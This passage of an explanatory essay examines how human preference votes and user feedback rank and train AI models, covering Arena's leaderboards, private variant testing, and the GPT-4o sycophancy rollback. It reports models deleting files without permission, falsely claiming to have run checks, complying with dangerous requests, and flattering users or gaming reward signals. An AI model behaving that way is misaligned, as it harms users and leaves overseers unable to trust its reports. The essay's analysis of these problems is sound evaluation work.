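Arena has labelled over 2 million claims this way. More than 1.3 million came from about 130,000 battles in its text ranking, and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 battles in its search ranking, where models can look things up. Text answers averaged five claims, of which 87% were true, and search answers nearly ten, of which 89% were true. That is roughly two false claims for every three text answers and one for every search answer. Arena calls the checking "very pedantic", so many of these errors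 may be trivial.

To combine the two signals, Arena looks for the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factual results

plus a small technical penalty. The weight w is 25% by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, this is heavy enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high while respecting people's preferences.

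With only two models, the combined win rate is a weighted average. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes against B but only 45% on factuality. Its combined score is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 45%, or about 56%, so it stays ahead. It would fall behind only if its factual score dropped below 20%. A model with 52% of the votes would fall behind with any factual score below 44%. The default weight therefore matters most when the vote is close.

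Most of the models at the top of the vote ranking lost points as the factuality weight rose. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained or held steady. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady, while Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell heavily. Most open-source models also fell, but mistral-medium-3.5 and a preview of Tencent's hy3 did not.

Vote scores have risen over time for nearly every developer, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. The Gemini 2.5 models remained Google's most factual, ahead of their successors. Grok became less factual with version 4.1 but recovered in later releases. These comparisons cover the models Arena ranked in July.

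Across models, vote scores and factuality had only a weak positive correlation, but this doesn't show that voters can't recognise errors. Voters also care whether an answer is useful, and a model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer. If the leading models make errors at similar rates, the differences between them may also be too small to affect many votes. A more direct test would count how often people chose the answer with more false claims within each battle. Arena could run this test because it has both votes and factuality results for the same battles.

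Arena also defends voters who reward style. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," it argues, because good formatting and prose are part of communicating well. Its main concern is that style can hide errors, and it thinks looking for those errors is better than penalising style in their place. This is a good reply as far as facts are concerned. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a ranking that gave them no credit would undervalue a real benefit. But the audit covers only claims that can be checked on the web. It could pass a tax answer in which every statement is true of vans in general but doesn't apply to the bookkeeper's client. It would also miss bad advice or a false report that the assistant had run tests.

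### What unbiased votes would miss

Even if voters had no biases and always chose the better answer, their votes could lead a developer to the wrong model, because a vote records which answer was better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) illustrates this with an example like the one below, though the numbers here are not from the paper. A model has three possible ways of answering and can't tell three kinds of question apart, so it must use the same approach for all of them. The table shows how much the user benefits in each case.

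| Approach | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Specialised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The direct approach beats both the careful and the specialised approaches on the same two questions out of three, so it wins two-thirds of its votes and finishes first. The careful approach gives the greatest total benefit but is never the best answer to any question. It loses narrowly on two questions, and avoiding a complete failure on the third earns it no extra votes.

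Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any starting model and any training method that uses only preferences, there is some goal for which the trained model falls well short of the best one the developer could have trained. Even with unlimited, error-free votes, the possible shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of approaches the model can choose between.

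Disagreement among voters doesn't fully supply the missing information, although a 51–49 split suggests a smaller difference than a 90–10 split. The researchers show that the problem remains even when voters' errors follow a version of the Bradley-Terry model.

The theorem describes a worst case, so it shows that a bad outcome is possible for some goal but not that it is common. The researchers note that training on preferences has worked well for following instructions and for safety. They expect the harm to fall mainly on robust strategies, such as going back to check a step, which do slightly worse on easy questions but better on hard ones. If they are right, collecting more or cleaner votes won't be enough, and developers will also need people to score how good each answer is.

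### How to check a set of votes

A company can test its votes for order effects by repeating a random tenth of them with the answers swapped, as *PARIKSHA* did. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose the same people judge 1,000 pairs twice and change their choice on 100. If they picked the answer shown first both times in 50 of those pairs, and the answer shown second both times in the other 50, the answers were probably close in quality. A split of 90 to 10 would be strong evidence of a preference for the first position. The same votes can also be used to check for length bias. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used one set of reversed pairs to measure whether people favoured a position and whether they favoured longer or shorter answers.

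Next, the company should fact-check a random sample of pairs, using checkers who don't know which answer won. Among the pairs where one answer is clearly more accurate, it can count how often that answer won. With 400 such pairs the margin of error is about five percentage points, so 60% would be clearly better than chance. It should then split the pairs by length and by tone. If the more accurate answer wins 70% of the time when it is longer and 45% when it is shorter, voters are giving length more weight than accuracy.

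The last check is to give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups, one voting at normal speed and the other with ample time and access to sources. Both groups should answer the same question, because a slower method isn't always a better one. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also scored answers against detailed lists of criteria. Scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes and voting took 1.9, yet the scores put the better answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for votes. Yang and colleagues suspect that length accounts for part of the votes' advantage, since the better answers were nearly always longer. Checklists also change what people value. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first looked for particular errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

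Suppose model A wins 58% of 400 quick votes and 49% of 400 careful ones. The nine-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly two to sixteen points, so quick voting very probably accounts for some of A's lead. Even the careful voters haven't used the answer yet, so some researchers ask people again after they have acted on it.

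## Judging an arena ranking

An arena ranking reflects any bias in the votes behind it, and the companies on the list also have a reason to chase votes. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. As long as nobody aims at votes, a model that wins more of them is probably the better model. But a developer that wants more votes can either improve its model's answers or add whatever else voters reward, such as length and a confident tone. Adding these features is often easier than improving the answers, and it doesn't help the user.

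### Who votes, and on what

In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Anyone can type anything, so the prompts reflect who visits the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leaned towards software developers and liked puzzles and maths problems. One released set of 33,000 prompts contained dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters (about 2,000 words), so our bookkeeper couldn't have pasted in a long lease. About a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates.

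The voters' stake in the answer differs too. A visitor who asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" already knows the answer and loses nothing if the model gets it wrong. The bookkeeper will put the model's answer in a tax return, so she has more reason to look closely, but she doesn't know the right answer and would miss an error that someone who knows it will catch.

A bigger difference from ordinary use is that Arena's voters have no history with the models they judge. The models are anonymous, so even someone who has voted every day for two years doesn't know which two they are comparing. The ranking therefore doesn't favour people who are new to Arena, and regulars probably count for more because they vote more often. But a model gets no credit for becoming more useful as a person learns how to work with it.

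Arena has moved slightly closer to ordinary use. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles partway through, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. They include the earlier conversation and involve longer and harder prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases by adding terms to the rating formula, as it does for style.

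The second correction is sensible for a ranking of strangers. But it may remove a real benefit to existing customers along with any effect of habit, because an answer that continues in the same format and manner is easier to work with.

### Private variants and the best of ten

Singh and colleagues audited 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, a developer that Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

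The researchers' central finding concerns private testing, in which Arena let some developers enter unreleased models under false names, collect votes on them and choose which one to release. The researchers gathered a sample of battles and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in a single month shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for questions about images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

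Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are identical. Suppose a company enters ten models, each with a true score of 1200, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company then releases the model with the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true one, or about 1215.

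| Equal models tested | Standard deviations above the true score | Excess if the error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |

A 15-point advantage means winning only 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it could move a model up two places, because the first ten models in LMArena's sample ranking were about seven points apart on average. The advantage should fade as the released model collects more votes. If the private votes end up as a tenth of all the votes on that model, only about 1.5 of the 15 points will remain.

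The simulation by Singh and colleagues produced much larger gains. They report about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in their detailed account. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since twenty variants should gain more than ten. Arena objected to an earlier plot that showed gains of over 100 points, so the larger figure may come from that plot.

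Either figure exceeds 15 because the simulated variants differ in skill as well as in luck. The spread of measured scores then has two sources:

spread of scores = √(spread of skill² + error²)

For the best of twenty to score 50 points above the average, the standard deviation of the scores has to be 50/1.87, or about 27 points. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of skill is √(27² − 10²), or about 25. Skill then accounts for 25²/27², or roughly 86%, of the variance, so about 43 of the 50 points would be real and 7 would be luck.

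In that case, most of the gain from private testing would be real, because the company would have found a variant that does win more votes. But "skill" here only means winning votes from Arena's visitors. Picking the best of twenty variants by that standard is a mild form of training on votes, and it selects for length and confidence along with quality. Collecting more votes would remove the luck but wouldn't fix this problem.

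Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They entered the same small model twice without telling Arena, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The error margins were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. A company that could see both scores would have known which version to release. Without them, it might have chosen the other version and ranked nine places lower.

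### Unequal access to the data

Each battle also gives the developer a real prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

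To estimate how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all three scored between 64% and 67%.

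Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model learned Arena's peculiarities rather than a general ability. The evidence only weakly supports that interpretation, because a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect an improvement in conversation, and practice on real people's questions may well help with other people's questions. A better comparison would measure how much of the gain remains on prompts from a different group of users, such as office workers.

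There is now more direct evidence that training on Arena votes can raise a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The method took FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image ranking, which is based on votes by people.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects only the prompts people sent while it was active, and those prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The researchers also ran a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of the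 others, because its old results still counted towards their ratings.

### Arena's reply

Arena acknowledged the private testing but disputed the researchers' interpretation of it. It said it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had many other developers. The Decoder quotes the company as trying to satisfy all requests for testing "within our capacity". That would be a fair answer to the charge of favouritism if every developer knew it could ask, but the absence of academic laboratories suggests that some didn't.

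In reply to criticism of selective publication, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that nobody can advertise the highest score from testing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because it doesn't address the main point. The rule stops a company from advertising a model that customers can't have, but the company can still test dozens, release whichever scored highest and leave the rest unpublished.

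Arena also denied that entering several variants automatically brings an advantage. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the numbers in the original plot of 100-point gains had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. That is a fair objection to a simulation whose result depends on how different the variants are, but it doesn't apply to the live tests, which used Arena's own site and voters.

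Arena also objected to the paper's figure for open models. It put their share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper now gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, or 38.6% together. The two sides nearly agree on the total, and the remaining disagreement is over which models count as "open".

Finally, Arena pointed out that its code and millions of user interactions are public, and said it was considering a fairer way of choosing which models to show. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on simultaneous tests, perhaps three per developer. Publishing every score would be more useful than setting a limit, since readers could then correct for the selection themselves.

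### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the ranking in early April 2025. People who tried it were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released.

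According to the data company Surge AI, the Arena version answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never gave the time. Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If Surge's judgement is right, those voters did about as well as random choice. But Surge competes with Arena and did the judging itself, so the number deserves little weight without a blind check by someone else.

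Customers were disappointed with Maverick partly because they got a different model from the one ranked on the Arena, which would have been misleading even if the votes were perfect. The case is also often cited as proof that voters prefer style to substance, but nobody gave the Arena version to regular users for a month, so we don't know whether they would have tired of it.

### A lead of one or two votes

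*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in every 50,000, could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena.

The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that do the most to keep the leader ahead, and then recalculates the whole ranking to confirm that the order has changed. Removing the same number of votes at random would rarely change the order. The result means that the top two models were practically tied and that a headline about first place depended on a couple of people's choices. It doesn't mean that the ranking as a whole is noise.

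Readers can use the error margins Arena publishes to judge how secure a model's lead is. A wide lead is much harder to overturn than a narrow one. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the next model by 107 points in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered more than a million sessions across 69 models.

The researchers found that rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were more robust than Arena's. They suspect this is because MT-bench uses expert judges and carefully written prompts.

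### What Arena measures now

By late 2026, votes between two answers were only part of what Arena measures. In June it launched Agent Arena, a ranking of models that carry out tasks such as writing software or preparing documents. The site assigns a model to each session at random and compares how the sessions turn out. If users confirmed success on 72% of tasks with one model and 68% across all of them, the model's estimated effect would be four percentage points. Arena began with five signals:

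- whether the user finally marked the task a success or a failure
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
- whether the model fixed its mistakes when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed computer command
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

In one week the site recorded about 160,000 tasks and more than 50,000 downloads of finished work. Verdicts on these tasks are a real improvement on votes about riddles because users wanted the results, could often run or open them, and judged them after several rounds of work. But users still judge within the session, so they can miss problems that appear later, such as a spreadsheet that looks right at first but fails at the end of the quarter.

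The signal for corrections measured only what happened after a user had complained, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right earned nothing. The signal for failed commands had the same flaw. Arena revised both in the autumn so that avoiding mistakes counts in a model's favour. In November it replaced the headline ranking with a new Agent Arena Index.

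AutoEval, which Arena launched in July 2026, replaces human voters with a reward model trained on millions of past votes. A new model answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model picks the winners. A ranking takes less than an hour instead of days. In a test on models released after the training data ended, Arena found a rank correlation of more than 0.98 between AutoEval's scores and those from live votes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

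A system that predicts votes this accurately will also reproduce any preference voters have for length or confidence. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before a live test. A developer that does so can choose the best of hundreds of variants, whereas Meta's 27 variants each needed the attention of thousands of people. Luck would have little effect on that choice, but selection for whatever pleases voters would be stronger.

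The Alignment Index, from October 2026, tracks faults that a satisfied user may not notice. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion (presenting unfinished work as finished). Across 27 models and 90,000 sessions, Arena found that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A user who believed such a claim would press the approve button, so an index based on approval would count the session as a success.

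Arena's newest ranking leaves out users' opinions, which makes sense because someone who wanted help with a scam would rate a model highly for complying. Arena ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations on 15 open-weight models in an isolated system. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

None of these measures follows the same user over time. AutoEval and the safety ranking involve no live users. Agent Arena and the Alignment Index both use the session as the unit of analysis. Because Agent Arena draws a model separately for each session, a person who returns a week later will probably get a different one. Linking each person's Agent Arena sessions wouldn't show how people fare after two months with one model, because hardly anyone would have used one for that long.

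Arena has good reason to assign models separately for each session, since sessions are plentiful and this gives precise results quickly. To study lasting benefit, it would have to assign each volunteer one model for several weeks, which would take far more people for the same precision. Arena may already be able to observe later outcomes, because users have been able to connect their GitHub repositories since August 2026. With their consent, it could check whether the code an agent wrote in March was still there in May.

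### Who pays for the ranking

Arena earns money from the industry it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, eight months after launching its first commercial product. AI companies and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. They pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, so Arena's revenue depends on them continuing to order tests. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

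Arena might favour a good customer. It responds that its public rankings remain a public good, that it publishes its ranking code and the history of its rankings, and that visitors vote without knowing which model is which. These are real protections. Arena's customers also compete with one another, so it would lose the trust of the rest if it favoured one. However, the complaint in 2025 was about private tests, and the published code can't be used to check which of those took place.

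Companies that pay Arena for analyses learn more about what its visitors like and can adjust their models to match. They may then all rise above companies that can't afford the analyses, without any of their models becoming more useful to a person who has relied on one for a year. This harm is more likely than favouritism, and Arena has little commercial reason to discourage it, because companies buy its analyses partly to climb the ranking.

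### Does a high rank predict continued use?

If rankings captured lasting benefit, people should keep using highly ranked models for longer. Nobody seems to have published a convincing test of this. One version of Maverick reached second place, and OpenRouter's usage study found that no group of developers who started using the released version stayed with it in large numbers. This is suggestive, but the ranked version was a different one, so their departure doesn't count against the votes it received.

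Even a perfect ranking would not fully predict continued use, because people also care about price and speed. Arena recommends Gemini 4 Carbon on its coding page as a "daily driver" because it performs nearly as well as the leading models at a tenth of the price.

A fair test would compare each model's Arena score at release with the share of its first users who were still active three months later, controlling for price and for users who had moved to a successor. It would need many models that people used through the same service, so that differences between apps didn't obscure differences between answers. OpenRouter already has the retention figures, and Arena has published its past scores.

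## Running product experiments and training on user feedback

A company with millions of users can find out what people like without using Arena. Its users' reactions can affect the product through both the rewards used in training and the A/B test that helps managers decide what to launch. If both rely on the same reactions, the test is a poor check on the training, because a model trained to get those reactions will do well on a test that measures them.

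In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates its models. Engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one updated model. Staff run automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on sessions they call "vibe checks" on that model before the A/B test begins.

### Splitting a test by tenure

Suppose a company tests a chattier version of its assistant, which explains more and suggests what to ask next. New users make up 20% of the test. They find it easier to get started, and the share who report getting what they came for rises by five points. The other 80% already know what they want, and their share falls by one point. The average change is

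0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1) = +0.2 points

A manager who sees only the average would launch the new version, even though it does worse with the group that makes up four-fifths of users.

The average also depends on the mix of users in the test. If new users are a share s of the total, the average equals 5s − (1 − s), or 6s − 1, which is positive whenever s is above one-sixth. The company would measure a gain of 0.8 points in a month with 30% new users and a loss of 0.4 in a month with 10%, even though the version affects each group the same way both times.

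This metric counts every user once, so it doesn't weigh new users above existing ones. But new users soon become existing ones, and if experience explains the difference between the groups, a person gains five points in her first month and loses one in each month after that. Her net gain falls to zero by the end of her sixth month and is negative from the seventh. The existing users' loss could also come from irritation at any change, which may wear off.

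Splitting this test into new and existing users makes the result clearer, even though smaller groups usually make estimates less precise. With 100,000 users on each version and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the average effect is about 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.2 points can't be distinguished from no effect. The margin is about 1.0 point for new users and 0.5 for existing users, so the five-point gain among new users and the one-point loss among existing users are both detectable.

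Companies should therefore report A/B test results by user tenure as well as on average. They should record each person's tenure when the test begins, because a version that drives people away changes who is left at the end. They should also choose the tenure groups in advance, since an analyst who tries twenty splits will probably find one that shows a loss by chance.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. A longer text of the story, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their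 choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

Early versions that relied heavily on this training did little better than before on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Arena did far better than expected. Daily active users also rose, in what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump", though the Journal gives no figure. Engineers kept using these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

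The rise in users means that OpenAI had seen that user signals helped before it prepared its April 2025 update. It doesn't prove that flattery had won those users over. The model may have become better at tasks like drafting an email, which are what most people want from ChatGPT and which science tests don't measure.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed that update for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test that followed, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it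 daily.

Besides the thumbs reward, the update included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says its testers were worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

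The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

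The version it restored, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

Training may not have been the only cause of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker had posted what he claimed was the update's system prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the prompt was genuine, it could have added to the flattery. OpenAI's first fix was to change the system prompt, but after investigating, the company blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. To measure how much each cause contributed, OpenAI would have to rebuild the update with one change removed at a time, and it has published no such experiment.

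OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. This supports the charge that companies give too much weight to first judgements. It doesn't settle the charge about newcomers, because none of these accounts separates the A/B results by how long people had used ChatGPT. HH might have brought back two-year users just as often as people who had joined that week.

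It's also unclear why users in the A/B test liked a version that the public mocked. The people who complained may not have been typical. Or perhaps people enjoy praise when it seems personal, but less so once screenshots show everyone else getting it too. An A/B test with few users would miss this second effect, however carefully the company broke down the results.

### The return to user signals

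In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

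Altman's "code red" memo followed on Monday 1 December, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms. He asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping Arena's ranking as an example of the goal. According to the Journal, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could now enjoy its benefits.

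Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, interprets the memo as a call for more engagement, even if sycophancy increases. The quoted words don't establish this, since "better use" could mean filtering out votes for flattery. But the stated target was a ranking based on votes, so a team could meet it without filtering any out.

An OpenAI spokeswoman replied, "We carefully balance user feedback with expert review". She said that this balance, along with safety systems and extensive testing, lets the company make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. OpenAI also said it had adjusted training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful. The training change is more reassuring than the expert review, because experts had also reviewed the April update and OpenAI launched it anyway. The value of their review depends on whether they can stop a launch, and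 OpenAI has since promised to give them more power to do so.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users' praise for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of these models can choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. This choice keeps one group's taste from setting the default for everyone. Warmth is also different from agreement, since a friendly assistant can still tell a bookkeeper that her client can't deduct a van.

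### How much weight feedback can carry

Whether user feedback does harm in training depends on its share of the total reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

candid = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

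They are equal when 0.2 = 0.6w, so the flattering answer wins once feedback has more than a third of the weight.

| Weight on feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

This explains how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose one team adds a thumbs-up reward with 20% of the weight, and another adds a reward for fitting what the assistant remembers about the user, also with 20%. The second reward happens to score each of these two answers the same as the first does. Each team tests its change alone and finds that the candid answer still wins, 0.74 to 0.66. With both changes, the main reward has only 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins, 0.72 to 0.68. The April update may have gone wrong in a similar way, although OpenAI hasn't published its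 weights.

No single weight is safe for every question, either. For advice about a quarrel, the main reward might score the less flattering answer only 0.05 higher, instead of 0.2. The flattering answer then scores higher overall once feedback has more than 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4) of the weight, or about 11%. A company could therefore choose a weight that works well for tax and programming questions and still get flattery in personal conversations, where users may be least able to check the advice.

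Research from 2026 disagrees about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far rewards tilt towards agreement across a range of models and datasets, and found that the tilt predicts which way a model's behaviour moves. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged.

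These results suggest that dropping thumbs-up data wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the researchers studied open preference datasets rather than reactions from a live product, and their largest model had eight billion parameters. Many of the example answers also came from commercial models that had already been through preference training, so some of the effect attributed to the earlier stage may have come from that training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also notes that an early study found sycophancy in models trained only on general text, but a later check on OpenAI's models of that kind didn't reproduce it. Even if most sycophancy comes from early training, a new reward can make one version worse than the last, which is what OpenAI believes happened in April 2025.

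### Live experiments at Meta and Chai

Meta has published an experiment with actual weights. Users of its Meta AI chatbot react with a heart to about one in every thousand replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

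| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Hearts had 9% of the total weight in the middle version and 23% in the last. The one-third threshold from the worked example doesn't apply to these weights because each reward was used on its own set of prompts.

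The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. To get it, Meta made the model's tone more cheerful in general, including for the great majority of users who never react to anything. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The "bye" column shows the model learning an incidental correlation in the data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it did so turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that wants longer conversations is unlikely to have chosen this result. Training on a reaction encourages whatever tends to accompany it, so the side effect won't always be flattery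 or an attempt to keep the user talking.

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal partly because hearts predicted whether new users would stay. Among new users, a ten-point higher share of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If retention were 40%, 8% higher odds would raise it to about 42%. Keener users may simply leave more hearts, in which case getting more hearts from other users wouldn't make them stay. Meta's choice of signal is the most direct evidence so far for the claim that metrics reward winning new users over serving existing ones. The researchers report no similar check on long-standing users, and no retention results from the A/B test itself.

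The smaller rise, 9.7%, is also less certain than it looks. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, but one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. If that similarity increased the variance by 17%, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant. The 28% rise is large enough to remain significant even if the variance increased much more.

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, had trained for engagement two years earlier. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had the chatbot draft four replies each time and used a reward model to pick one. They compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

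| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. Chai normally screened versions in a test of about twelve hours, and ran the 30-day test only on those that beat the previous best on conversation length. If the short test had ranked the three models by conversation length in the same order as the table, a company that kept only the winner would have chosen the worst one for retention.

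The short tests included both new and existing users, but the retention test included only new ones, with at least 10,000 in each group. The 30.3% gain therefore applies to new users. Chai also did not measure whether people were better off, though return visits are a fairer measure for an entertainment app than for one that people ask about tax.

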